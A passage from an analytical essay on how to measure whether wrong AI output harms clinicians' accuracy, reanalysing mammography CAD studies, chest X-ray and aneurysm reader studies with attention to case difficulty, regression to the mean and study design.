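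"Weaker" may also be the wrong word for the Study 1 readers, because they made fewer false alarms. They recalled 6% of the unmarked normal cases, compared with 12% among unaided readers, and 8% of the incorrectly marked normal cases, compared with 13%. The average reader using CAD recalled about 18 of the 60 women, and the average unaided reader recalled about 24. The Study 1 readers were more reluctant to recall anyone, which leads to fewer false alarms but more missed cancers.

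Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how many more cancers readers would miss if they became more reluctant to recall any case. In its simplest form, each case arouses some degree of suspicion, with one normal distribution for cancers and another for normal cases, and the reader recalls every case above a threshold. Raising the threshold enough to cut false alarms on unmarked cases from 12% to 6% would lower recall of unmarked cancers from 46% to about 32%, still 11 points above the 21% that readers with CAD achieved. The same calculation for incorrectly marked cases predicts a fall in cancer recall from 66% to 55%, close to the actual 53%. General reluctance to recall could therefore account for nearly all of the loss on incorrectly marked cancers, but for only about half of the loss on unmarked ones.

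The calculation cannot show why the readers were reluctant. If they were already reluctant before they saw the CAD output, CAD did not cause the cancers they missed for that reason. If a blank printout reassured them, CAD both prevented false alarms and caused them to miss cancers. The harm from missing marks could be as little as 8 points or as much as 25, depending on which explanation is right.

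### Were some of the cancers invisible?

Alberdi and colleagues also had six of the most senior or experienced Study 2 readers, two from each screening centre, look at the 30 cancers again. This time the readers knew each cancer's location and type. They ranked the films on technical quality, breast density, and how hard the cancer was to detect and to interpret. They also estimated what proportion of readers would recall each cancer.

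The judges' average estimates correlated strongly (0.843) with the number of Study 2 readers who had recalled each cancer. This is encouraging for researchers who want a measure of difficulty but have no unaided readings. The correlation is probably somewhat too high, though, because the judges were six of the nineteen readers whose behaviour they were estimating, and they could look up their own earlier decisions.

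*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) had no independent ratings of difficulty, so it defined difficulty as 1 minus the unaided accuracy of the eight pathologists in the study. That definition matches the concept well, but it uses the same readings to measure difficulty and to judge the benefit of the AI, an overlap that ratings from separate experts avoid.

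For seven of the cancers, at least half of the judges expected almost no reader to recall them. At least two judges called one of these visible but difficult. Alberdi and colleagues concluded that the other six were probably "occult", meaning undetectable on a mammogram, and repeated the analysis without them. CAD had left four of the six unmarked and put marks in the wrong places on the other two.

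Average sensitivity on the remaining 24 cancers was 61% with CAD and 73% without it, still a significant difference. For the unmarked cancers, the figures were now 33% and 54%. The aided gap between correctly marked and unmarked cancers shrank from 60 points to 48, of which 36 were present without CAD:

48 = 36 − 9 + 21

After the exclusions, the loss on unmarked cancers fell from 25 points to 21. If the excluded cancers had been invisible, the loss should have risen. CAD cannot make readers miss a cancer they would never have seen, so including such cancers lowers the measured loss through a floor effect.

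The published percentages imply that unaided readers recalled the six "occult" cancers in nearly half of their readings, while readers with CAD recalled them in fewer than a fifth. Every reader with CAD missed two of these cancers, but six of the nineteen unaided readers recalled one of them and four recalled the other. Unaided readers recalled only about 12% of normal cases. The judges had ranked the cancers well but badly underestimated how often readers would recall the hardest ones. A high correlation does not rule out this error, because it measures agreement about the order of the cancers, not about how often readers recalled them.

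The unaided readers may have seen faint signs of these cancers, or they may have recalled the women for some other reason. Most of the judges rated five of the six sets of films as technically poor, and nearly all rated the breasts as dense, so a cautious reader might have wanted further tests without seeing a tumour. The readers had marked on paper where they saw something suspicious, and those marks could show whether they had seen the cancers. In their 2008 paper, Alberdi and colleagues said they might analyse the data from these experiments feature by feature.

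Whatever the reason for the recalls, the exclusion was a demanding check because it removed cancers on which the two groups differed by more than 25 points, and a substantial loss remained after it. But the new figures for unmarked cancers come from only five cases, and they depend more on how the 9-point deficit is explained. Applying the odds calculation to the unaided figure of 54% predicts 36% for the Study 1 readers, only 3 points above the 33% they achieved. If those readers' odds of recalling a cancer were lower by the same factor for every cancer, the exclusion leaves almost no loss specific to the missing marks.

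### Two groups of readers without random allocation

Comparing the studies controls for case difficulty but not for differences between the readers. Alberdi and colleagues would have preferred to allocate readers at random but could not because they planned Study 2 only after seeing the results of Study 1. They recruited new readers partly because few were available and partly because anyone from Study 1 might have remembered the cases.

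They describe the two groups as equivalent in experience and qualifications, but 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it. This imbalance probably made little difference, although if radiologists are better at finding cancers, it favoured the CAD group and hid part of the loss. In the official report on the earlier trial, *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005) found no significant difference between professions. The 95% confidence interval for unaided sensitivity was 75% to 81% for radiologists and 71% to 81% for radiographers. However, that trial included only five breast clinicians, a group that made up almost a third of the readers in Study 2.

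The readers also differed, less obviously, in their experience of the trial. All the readers with CAD had taken part in it, compared with 11 of the 19 without. The trial's sets contained between 15 and 25 cancers each, and Alberdi and colleagues had indications that readers adjust their decisions to the number of cancers they expect. A reader who expected no more than 25 cancers might have become stricter about recalling cases in a set that contained 30. Study 1 had more such readers, so this habit could have lowered recall there even if the CAD marks had no influence.

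All twenty readers from Study 1 and eleven from Study 2 had read the trial's 180 cases without CAD, and Alberdi and colleagues had access to those results. They could have compared the two groups' unaided scores to see whether the Study 1 readers were already weaker or more reluctant to recall. The paper does not include this comparison, which could have narrowed the range of 8 to 25 points considerably.

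Random allocation would have left only chance differences between the groups. Paired designs, in which each reader interprets the cases both with and without the software, remove stable differences between readers.

### A tool that failed twice as often as readers expected

The readers in Study 1 had learned to use CAD when it missed about 30% of cancers, and nobody told them that it would miss 67% in this study. One in three unmarked cases in Study 1 was a cancer, compared with roughly one in six in the trial's sets.

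Only ten of the twenty readers returned the questionnaire about the new set, but their answers suggest that the change was hard to notice. Four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and eight thought the cases were as easy as the earlier ones or easier. Five found the marks more useful because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones. They were probably right that there were fewer, since the published counts show that CAD left 18 of the 30 normal cases unmarked, compared with 6 to 11 in each of the trial's larger groups of normal cases. The counts imply a specificity of 60%, although the text of the paper gives 27%.

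Because CAD failed unusually often in the study, the overall sensitivity of 52% does not predict sensitivity in clinics. The 18-point loss on cancers that CAD missed is more likely to carry over, since clinicians who encounter a rare CAD failure have also learned from experience that the tool is usually right. Suppose the same loss applied in a clinic where CAD missed 10% of cancers. Overall sensitivity would fall by 1.8 points, compared with 12 points in Study 1, and the benefit of correct marks might outweigh that loss.

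The experiments also differed from clinical practice in that half of the women had cancer, whereas hardly any women in a screening programme do. The high proportion of cancers may have affected the size of the loss, but it cannot explain the difference between the studies, because both groups read the same set. Alberdi and colleagues note in their 2005 summary that readers in the British programme can consult earlier mammograms and usually work in pairs, discussing doubtful cases. A second reader might catch some of the cancers that a blank printout causes the first to miss.

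Gilbert, McGee and colleagues (2005), in *The Effect of CAD Prompts on Reader Behaviour*, tested CAD under conditions closer to normal screening and reached the more reassuring conclusion that the absence of a CAD mark had done no harm. Two readers had originally interpreted each of 10,267 mammograms from two British centres, and a single reader now reinterpreted each one with CAD. The software marked 83 of the 90 cancers found at the original screening, leaving seven unmarked, but Gilbert and colleagues report that the single reader recalled eight unmarked cancers that the original pair had found. One of these counts must be slightly off, but the single reader evidently missed few or none of the unmarked cancers.

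However, the original readers had found those seven or eight cancers without CAD, so these were not the hardest ones to find. The films also included 233 from women whose cancers were found only later. With these included, CAD left about 200 cancers unmarked, and the single reader recalled 29 of them. Many of the others may have been invisible at the time, or the reader may have passed some because CAD had not marked them. No single reader interpreted the same films without CAD, so the study cannot separate these explanations any better than Study 1 could on its own.

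## A reanalysis that measured the difficulty of each cancer

The UK trial that preceded Study 1 has the unaided readings that Gilbert and colleagues' study lacks. Each of its 50 readers interpreted all 180 cases both with and without CAD. Taylor and colleagues randomized the order separately for each reader and found no significant effect of CAD on average sensitivity or specificity. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the readings to see whether these averages hid benefits on some cancers and harm on others. The method required a numerical measure of each cancer's difficulty, which can also be used to try to compare cases where the AI was wrong with equally hard cases where it was right.

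### How difficulty and ability entered the analysis

Povyakalo and colleagues defined the difficulty of a cancer as the share of unaided readers who missed it. The average was 0.24. Eighteen of the 60 cancers had a difficulty of zero, because all 50 readers recalled them. For the readers, the researchers used a measure of discriminating ability known as Youden's index:

ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

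A reader who recalls women at random scores 0 at any recall rate, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76 without CAD.

The researchers then fitted two logistic regressions to the readings of the cancers, one for unaided readings and one for aided. A logistic regression predicts the log odds of an event, here a recall, as a sum of terms. The candidate terms were difficulty and ability (both converted to log odds), their squares and cubes, and products of the two, which allow the effect of difficulty to vary with the reader's ability. A stepwise procedure started from a constant and added or dropped one term at a time for as long as this lowered the Akaike information criterion, a measure of misfit plus a penalty of 2 per coefficient to discourage terms that fit only noise.

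Subtracting one prediction from the other gives the estimated impact of CAD for a given difficulty and ability:

impact = aided probability of recall − unaided probability of recall

### CAD missed the cancers that readers missed

Povyakalo and colleagues divided the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5 and the readers at an ability of 0.65.

| Share of cancers detected | 45 easier cancers | 15 harder cancers |
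|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating readers, unaided | 90% | 29% |
| 6 most discriminating readers, unaided | 92% | 40% |
| CAD alone | 82% | 27% |

CAD was least reliable on the cancers for which readers most needed help. The counts behind the last row add up to 41 correctly marked cancers (37 easier and 4 harder), but the paper elsewhere gives 45. CAD did much worse on the harder cancers whichever group the missing four belong to. It marked 91% of the easier group if all four were easier, and 53% of the harder group if all four were harder.

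The difficulty gap was correspondingly large. Alberdi and colleagues had already published error rates from the same trial in their 2005 summary. Unaided readers recalled 86.0% of the cancers that CAD marked correctly and 42.9% of those it missed. With CAD, the figures were 87.6% and 40.6%. The identity from the first section gives

87.6 − 40.6 = (86.0 − 42.9) + (87.6 − 86.0) − (40.6 − 42.9)

47.0 = 43.1 + 1.6 + 2.3

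More than nine tenths of the gap seen with CAD was therefore also present without it. The 2.3-point loss on the AI-wrong cancers was not statistically significant and was far smaller than the 18-point difference between Study 1 and Study 2. The trial contained few unmarked cancers, the type that produced the largest losses in Study 1, and its paired design excluded differences between groups of readers.

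Wrong output may still have been harmful, even though the loss was small. On AI-wrong cancers, 89 decisions were right without CAD and wrong with it, while 73 changed in the opposite direction. These counts imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of between 5 and 6 points to a gain of about 1 point. The interval would be wider if it accounted for all these decisions being about the same 15 cancers.

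### A loss among six readers

With CAD, the 44 less discriminating readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six most discriminating readers recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer of the harder ones (3.4 to 25.7). Povyakalo and colleagues concluded that the original trial had found no average effect because systematic benefits and harms cancelled each other out.

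CAD seems to have made little difference on average mainly because its benefit was small, with cancellation playing only a minor part. A gain of 1.6 points over 1,977 readings is about 32 extra recalls, and a loss of 14.5 points over 89 readings is about 13 fewer. Across all 60 cancers, the 50 readers had 741 misses without CAD and 724 with it, a net gain of 17 recalls in 2,994 readings, or 0.6 points. Without the loss among the six readers, the gain would have been about 30 recalls, or 1 point.

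The confidence interval for the 14.5-point loss also understates the uncertainty. Povyakalo and colleagues, who describe their analysis as exploratory, plotted the estimated impact and then chose cut-offs that seemed to separate benefit from harm. The interval does not account for that choice. In the 2005 analysis of the same readings, benefit changed to harm at a difficulty of about 0.6 instead of 0.5.

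Regression to the mean may also explain some of the loss. A reader's score reflects both skill and luck, so readers chosen for their high scores will tend to do worse the next time, with or without software. The six readers were chosen for their unaided scores, and without the software they had recalled 40% of the harder cancers, compared with 29% for the other readers. If that lead was entirely luck, their recall would have fallen by 11 points in any new set of readings, which is most of the 14.5-point loss.

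Povyakalo and colleagues thought regression to the mean was unimportant because the readers' ability was not significantly correlated with their sensitivity (p = 0.08). But that is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The correlation also covers all 60 cancers, whereas the loss occurred on the 15 harder ones, where the six readers had a clear lead.

The estimates for correctly marked cancers add to the doubt. When the researchers fitted their models to these 45 cancers alone, the largest estimated drop in recall was from 70% to 28%, for a reader with an ability of 0.758 and a cancer with a difficulty of 0.46. A correct mark is unlikely to make a reader stop recalling a cancer. Only one of the 50 readers had an ability above 0.75, so the estimate could easily reflect chance variation in that person's results, exaggerated by a flexible curve.

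The gain on the easier cancers is better supported. The less discriminating group included 44 of the 50 readers, so good and bad luck must have nearly averaged out. If the other six readers' 11-point lead was entirely luck, it came from about ten extra recalls. Losing ten recalls to bad luck across the 44 readers' roughly 2,600 readings would have lowered their recall rate by only 0.4 points.

### Why the hardest cancers show the smallest losses

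Povyakalo and colleagues found no significant effect of CAD across the 15 cancers the AI got wrong, even among the six most discriminating readers. In a regression fitted to those cancers, however, the estimated effect varied widely with difficulty. At a difficulty of 0.62, estimated recall fell from 47% without CAD to 31% with it, a significant loss of 16 percentage points. At a difficulty of 0.92, it fell from 7% to 3%, which was not significant. The two estimates are for readers of similar ability (0.67 and 0.63).

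The smaller loss reflects a floor effect, since recall that starts at 7% cannot fall by more than 7 points. When the same estimates are expressed as odds, the reduction was at least as great for the hardest cancers. CAD multiplied the odds of recall by about 0.5 at the lower difficulty and by about 0.4 at the higher one.

The same change in odds can change accuracy by different numbers of percentage points. Halving the odds of a correct answer lowers accuracy from 90% to 82%, from 50% to 33%, or from 10% to 5%. Wrong output therefore lowers accuracy by the most points on cases of middling difficulty. When an AI errs mainly on very hard cases, a loss of a few points may mean that readers resisted the wrong output, or that they had few correct answers to lose. Readers' unaided accuracy on the AI-wrong cases helps to tell these apart, because it is the largest loss possible.

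A floor effect only partly explains the small loss in the UK trial. Unaided readers recalled 43% of the cancers the AI got wrong, so recall had considerable room to fall.

### Comparing cases of equal difficulty

Once every case has a measured difficulty, an investigator can match each AI-wrong case with an AI-right case that is equally hard. Alternatively, the investigator can sort the cases into bands of difficulty, find the aided gap within each band, and average the results, giving each band a weight equal to its share of the AI-wrong cases:

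adjusted gap = sum over bands of [weight × (aided accuracy on AI-right cases − aided accuracy on AI-wrong cases)]

In the invented study from the first section, where readers ignored the AI, accuracy was 90% on all the easy cases and 50% on all the hard ones. The gap within each band is zero, so adjusting for difficulty removes the whole 21-point gap.

Even a perfect adjustment for difficulty does not isolate the harm from wrong AI output. Among equally hard cases, the gap in aided accuracy between those the AI got right and those it got wrong combines the benefit of right output with the harm of wrong output. An investigator who measured difficulty from unaided readings can instead compare aided with unaided accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong, which is simpler and needs fewer assumptions. Matching cases on difficulty is more useful when there are no unaided readings and difficulty is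 measured another way, such as by expert ratings.

It also requires enough cases to compare. In the UK trial, the AI was wrong on only four to eight of the 45 easier cancers and right on only four to eight of the 15 harder ones, depending on how one resolves the inconsistent counts. Wider bands provide more cases but leave differences in difficulty within each band. In a band running from 0.5 to 1, the AI-right cases might have difficulties near 0.55 and the AI-wrong cases near 0.9. The adjusted gap would still include a 35-point difference in difficulty.

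Two cancers can also be equally difficult for different reasons. Half of readers might miss one because they never notice it, and half might miss another because they notice it but judge it harmless. The absence of a CAD mark could reassure readers about the cancer they noticed while making no difference to the one they overlooked.

The direction of an AI error can matter as well. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed readings in which 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, from 0 to 100. AI output 20 to 60 points too low reduced the radiologists' error by 2 to 3 points, while output too high by the same amount increased it by 3 to 5. The radiologists may have tended to overestimate probabilities, in which case low output would have moved their estimates in the right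 direction. Matching on the size of the unaided error would not reveal this tendency.

### When matching creates a gap

Matching can also produce a gap where none existed, because a difficulty score based on a few readings partly reflects luck. Suppose two unaided readers interpret each case, and the AI has no effect on any reader. The true difficulty, meaning the chance that an unaided reader misses the case, is 10% for every case the AI gets right and 50% for every case it gets wrong. An investigator matches cases that exactly one of the two readers missed, which are 18% of the AI-right cases and 50% of the AI-wrong cases. The matched groups appear equally hard, because unaided accuracy is 50% in both.

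In a fresh set of readings, accuracy will be 90% on the matched AI-right cases and 50% on the matched AI-wrong ones. The AI-right cases looked hard only because one reader of each had erred by chance. If the fresh readings are the aided ones, the investigator will find a 40-point gap after trying to adjust for difficulty, and an apparent 40-point benefit from AI output that had no effect.

The same problem arises in studies that compare changes over time in two groups. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* warns that matching the groups on outcomes from before the treatment reduces bias in some settings but creates it in others through regression to the mean.

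The remedy is to measure difficulty with different readings from those used as the baseline. One group of readers can establish how hard each case is, while another interprets the cases with and without the AI. If there are too few readers for two groups, the investigator can calculate difficulty separately for each reader, using only the other readers' unaided decisions. This prevents one person's lucky or unlucky reading from affecting both the difficulty score and the baseline.

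The precaution would have changed little in the UK trial, because leaving out one of the 50 readers changes a cancer's difficulty by at most 2 points. By chance alone, cancers that looked unusually hard without CAD should look easier in another set of readings, and unusually easy ones should look harder. Povyakalo and colleagues found the opposite, with gains on the easier cancers and losses on the harder ones. Regression to the mean therefore threatens their results mainly through the choice of the six readers.

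### How Yu and colleagues separated skill from luck

Yu and colleagues faced the same problem with readers' ability when they asked whether weaker radiologists benefit more from AI. They defined a radiologist's benefit as unaided error minus aided error, and tested whether it increased with unaided error. An unlucky unaided reading raises both quantities, which makes weak radiologists appear to benefit and strong ones appear to suffer. Their derivation shows that a simple regression estimates

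slope = (covariance of true benefit and true unaided error + noise variance) ÷ (variance of true unaided error + noise variance)

The noise in the numerator creates a positive slope even if ability and benefit are unrelated. The noise in the denominator shrinks the slope towards zero, an effect called attenuation.

To remove the noise from the numerator, Yu and colleagues measured a radiologist's benefit on one case and unaided error on all the others, then repeated this for each case. They corrected the attenuation by dividing the slope by the estimated share of variance in unaided error that came from real differences between radiologists.

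Measuring unaided error and the benefit from AI on separate cases changed the conclusion. When the same cases were used for both, the slope was 0.357 and highly significant, which would mean that each extra point of unaided error added roughly a third of a point of benefit. With separate cases, the slope was still positive but no longer significant. In the group with the lowest unaided error, the apparent harm from AI shrank from 1.1 points to 0.25, and the confidence interval for the smaller estimate included zero.

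The uncorrected analysis therefore made the best radiologists seem to do worse with AI, as the six most discriminating readers in the UK trial appeared to do with CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues could have made a similar correction by ranking the readers on the normal cases and half the cancers, then measuring the effect of CAD on the other half.

Ability may still matter a little. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, studied 227 radiologists from the same data collection and also measured each one's ability on cases other than the one used for the outcome. Radiologists whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation higher improved by 0.34 points less with AI (p = 0.052). When the comparison was between radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, the difference was 0.69 points (p = 0.005). The UK trial found a much larger difference in the same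 direction, but the two results are not directly comparable. Martin averaged over 15 findings on which unaided accuracy was already 90%, which would dilute a large loss on a few hard cases.

### Why a case intercept does not correct for difficulty

Regression models for reader studies often include a random intercept for each case, a number that allows some cases to be harder than others. This sounds like a correction for difficulty, but it does not remove the confounding when every reading is aided. Such a model might be

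log odds of a correct answer = *a* + *b* × wrong + case intercept + reader intercept

where "wrong" is 1 for an AI-wrong case and 0 for an AI-right one. The model assumes that the case intercepts come from a single distribution with a mean of zero, whether the AI was right or wrong. The intercepts can therefore describe how cases vary around the average for their group, but any difference between the two averages goes into *b*. In the invented study, where readers ignored the AI, the odds of a correct answer on AI-wrong cases were 0.32 times the odds on AI-right cases. A model with case intercepts would attribute a difference of about that size to wrong output.

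The intercepts are still useful for calculating uncertainty. Twenty readings of one case contain less information than one reading each of twenty cases, so a model without case intercepts would give confidence intervals that are too narrow.

Estimating a separate, unrestricted intercept for each case does not help either. The AI is right or wrong about a case regardless of who reads it, so "wrong" never varies within a case. Lowering *b* by any amount and raising the intercepts of all the AI-wrong cases by the same amount would fit the data equally well, so *b* cannot be determined from aided readings alone.

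Unaided readings provide that information, because the same case then appears both with and without the output:

log odds of a correct answer = *a* + *b* × aided + *c* × wrong + *e* × (aided × wrong) + case intercept + reader intercept

Here *c* is the difficulty gap in log odds. The effect of right output is *b*, and the effect of wrong output is *b* + *e*, where *e* is the interaction.

Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a model of this kind in *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*. Thirty-two clinicians listened to voice recordings and classified each as healthy or as one of six types of voice disorder. One to two weeks later, they reviewed their choices with an AI assessment in view. Accuracy rose from 55.2% to 70.0% when the AI was right and fell from 38.6% to 29.9% when it was wrong. With the AI assessment in view, clinicians were therefore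 40 points more accurate on cases the AI got right than on cases it got wrong. Nearly 17 points of that gap came from case difficulty, 15 from the benefit of correct AI assessments and 9 from the damage done by incorrect ones.

The interaction in their model had an odds ratio of 3.86, which compares the effect of correct AI output with that of incorrect output and so doesn't measure harm alone. In the raw percentages, correct output multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.9 and incorrect output multiplied them by 0.68. The ratio of the two is 2.8, and more of it comes from benefit than from harm. The model's figure is higher partly because odds ratios usually move further from 1 when a model accounts for differences between readers and between patients. Hou and colleagues treat the interaction as exploratory. Every clinician also worked unaided first, so the 9-point loss combines the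 effect of the AI with the effect of a second look.

In the UK trial, the interaction between CAD's effect and its correctness was significant, but the harm when CAD was wrong was not. When CAD was wrong, 89 of the cancer decisions that changed between the two conditions were worse with CAD and 73 were better, compared with 113 worse and 147 better when CAD was right. Alberdi and colleagues calculated an odds ratio of 1.58 between the two sets of changes (p = 0.027). Their test treated the decisions as independent, but an analysis that compared cancers instead of decisions also gave a significant result (p = 0.045). The effect of CAD therefore seems to have depended on whether it was right, which is compatible with a benefit from correct marks and no harm from wrong ones.

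Yu and colleagues used a linear version of the interaction model and found that AI assistance reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points when the AI's own error was below 20, but increased it by 16.8 points when the AI's error was above 80. Difficulty alone cannot explain the 16.8-point increase, because each figure compares aided with unaided readings in the same error range. Difficulty could still affect the comparison between the two figures, because the X-rays on which the AI was badly wrong may differ from the others in ways that made radiologists more or less open to influence. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the AI's error from the patient's case, and suggest using artificially set predictions in future experiments.

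## Mammography and pathology studies in which readers serve as their own controls

A paired design holds case difficulty and the reader's skill constant. The UK CAD trial used one, but its software missed too few cancers to estimate the effect of wrong output precisely. Researchers at the University of Nottingham have since assembled a test set on which a modern AI product made many more mistakes. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later, they interpreted the same cases with prompts from Lunit's software. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

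Forty of the women had cancer. The AI had marked 26 of these cancers and missed 14. It had also placed false marks on 14 of the 20 normal cases.

### The same 39% after a loss and a gain

| AI-wrong cases | Number | Median accuracy unaided | Median accuracy with AI | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed | 14 | 71% | 39% | −32 |
| Normal cases the AI marked | 14 | 21% | 39% | +18 |

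Readers using the AI had the same 39% accuracy on both kinds of AI error, but this doesn't show that both kinds did the same harm. On the normal cases that the AI had marked, readers raised false alarms on 79% without the AI and 61% with it, so the 61% rate alone is not evidence of deference.

Combining the two kinds of error would hide both changes. If the medians were averages, accuracy on all 28 AI-wrong cases would have fallen only from 46% to 39%.

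The cases the AI got wrong were extremely hard. Unaided readers recalled 79% of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, compared with 71% of the women whose cancers it had missed. This weakens the argument that physicians in the fetal ultrasound study deferred to the AI's false positives, because an AI's false positives can include cases on which most unaided readers also raise a false alarm.

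With 14 cases, a median of 71% means 10 cancers, and 39% means 5.5, midway between the two middle readers. But medians are an awkward summary of paired data, because the difference between them can differ from a typical reader's loss. Suppose three readers find 5, 10 and 11 cancers unaided, and 4, 5 and 10 respectively with the AI. The median falls by five cancers, although two of the three readers lost only one. The average of the ten readers' individual changes would be a better summary.

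The p-values suggest that the changes were widespread. Taib and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and compares the ranks of the increases with those of the decreases. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives p-values of 0.002 for the loss and 0.004 for the gain. With ten readers, the smallest possible p-value in the exact two-sided test is 2 ÷ 2¹⁰, or 0.002, which requires all ten to change in the same direction. If the researchers applied this version to the readers' scores, all ten readers recalled fewer of the missed cancers with the AI, and at least nine raised fewer false alarms on the wrongly marked normal cases.

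### Did readers become more reluctant to recall anyone?

Readers recalled fewer women in both groups when they had the AI. A general reluctance to recall could explain this, as it might in Study 1. The odds of recalling a wrongly marked normal case fell from about 3.7 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1. The same proportional fall in odds would have lowered recall of the missed cancers from 71% to 51%. General reluctance could therefore account for about 20 of the 32 points lost, leaving about 12 specific to the missed cancers.

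This split assumes that the false marks themselves had no effect. If they made readers more suspicious, the general reluctance must have been stronger and could explain more of the loss. If they made readers less suspicious, the reluctance explains less.

A false mark could lower suspicion because the software gives each marked area a score from 0 to 100 and displayed any area that scored at least 10. AuntMinnie describes a normal mammogram with three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it unaided, but only two did with the AI. A reader may take a score of 10 to mean that the area is probably harmless. The output is a false positive under the researchers' definition, even though its scores may have correctly indicated that the marked areas were probably harmless.

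The reading order may also have caused the reluctance. Everyone read unaided first, so any change in their habits over the six weeks would be mistaken for an effect of the AI. Pauling and colleagues used the same fixed order in their fracture study, and their radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the second round.

Practice and memory are less likely explanations. Practice should have helped readers find cancers, so it cannot easily explain a fall in sensitivity. A reader who remembered a case from six weeks earlier would probably repeat the first answer, which would reduce the AI's measured effect.

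The mix of cases may have mattered more, because two thirds of the women in the test set had cancer. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists who read a cancer-enriched set without AI had markedly higher sensitivity and lower specificity than the original screening assessments. AI support lowered their sensitivity by 7% and raised their specificity by 28%. An enriched set may therefore make unaided readers recall more women than usual, and some of the apparent effect of AI may be that readers move back towards their normal habits.

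The 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly would provide a partial check on whether readers had become more reluctant to recall in general. If they had, they should have recalled fewer of these cancers too, unless the correct marks offset the reluctance. The abstract does not give the readers' sensitivity for these cancers.

In the UK trial, which randomized the order of the readings, recall of the cancers that CAD missed fell by only 2.3 points. The fixed reading order in Nottingham may explain part of the difference, but the older software also made frequent false marks, which gave readers good reason to pay less attention to it.

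### Small changes in eye movements

Alberdi and colleagues could not tell whether their readers had searched unmarked films less carefully or had seen the cancers and dismissed them. For cancers that the AI missed, the Nottingham eye-tracking data show 0.47 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second when readers worked unaided and 0.44 when they used the AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib and colleagues as attributing the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses".

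However, the fixation rate fell by only 6%, while median recall of these cancers fell by almost half. A more direct test would check whether each reader's gaze had rested on the cancer. Among readers who did not recall the woman, this would separate those who looked at the cancer but misjudged or dismissed it from those who never searched that area.

Fixations were also slightly shorter with the AI, at 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56. The abstract reports this for the AI's false positives, but AuntMinnie reports it for the false negatives. The abstract is probably right, because Hall quotes the researchers describing a "more superficial review of FP prompts". Readers' decisions on those cases improved, so shorter fixations did not necessarily mean worse reading.

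Hall reports that Taib and colleagues also found no change in fixations when the AI output was correct. This is some evidence against a general practice effect, which should have changed eye movements on every kind of case. But a reader looking at an unmarked mammogram cannot know whether the AI has missed a cancer or correctly found nothing, so if the absence of marks reduces searching, it should do so in both situations. The set contained only six correctly unmarked cases, too few to rule out a change of a few percent.

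Case difficulty may also affect the reading-time results. Median reading time was 25 seconds for cases without prompts and 34 seconds for those with four or more, and the researchers warn that extra prompts could slow readers down. Complicated mammograms probably get more prompts and take longer to read unaided. Subtracting each case's unaided reading time would separate the effect of the prompts from that of case difficulty.

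Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should prioritize reducing false negatives, because readers may dismiss false positives. The large loss on missed cancers supports that priority. The reason given for it is less well supported, since readers still recalled 61% of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked.

### False marks that did raise suspicion

False marks had the opposite effect in a study of cerebral aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without AI. Ten scans had at least one false mark, usually on a normal loop or branch of an artery, and the other ten had only correct marks. The readers rated each stretch of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly absent) to 4 (certainly present).

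| Readers | Certain that the falsely marked area was normal, unaided | With AI | p-value for the change in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three residents, under a year of neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 0.002 |
| Three board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 0.18 |
| Three board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 0.59 |

All three groups were about equally sure of the same areas without the AI, so a difference in how suspicious the areas looked cannot explain why the residents changed their ratings most. The number of falsely marked areas for which the residents recommended a follow-up MRI also rose from 9 to 21.

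Many of the changed ratings did not amount to a wrong diagnosis, because Kim and colleagues counted a rating of 2 ("likely not present") as negative when they calculated specificity. The residents' specificity fell from 81% to 66%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.20), and specificity across all nine readers was 79% both with and without the AI. Much of the change in suspicion would not appear in an analysis of yes-or-no diagnoses alone.

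Reading order is less of a concern than in Nottingham. Readers used the AI for one half of the scans and read the other half unaided, then switched the halves in a second session at least four weeks later. If readers became more or less suspicious between sessions, the change would affect both conditions, though it would not cancel completely because one half had four scans with false marks and the other had six. Even if all nine readers began with the same half, only a fifth of the change would remain in the comparison.

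Kim and colleagues may have encouraged deference by first showing readers five examples of correct AI marks to build trust, and then telling them to look at the AI's marks before examining each scan. The study also left out false negatives, the errors that were most harmful in Nottingham. Many readers said they assumed the software was highly sensitive and worried little about aneurysms it might miss.

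Unaided accuracy helps explain why false marks raised suspicion among the aneurysm readers but not the Nottingham readers. The Nottingham readers were right on only 21% of the wrongly marked cases before they had the AI, so false marks could lower their accuracy by 21 points at most. The aneurysm readers were initially certain that 56 of the 90 areas were normal, which left much more room for suspicion to rise. Experience probably also contributed, since the Nottingham readers were more like the neuroradiologists than the residents.

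### Correct estimates that became wrong

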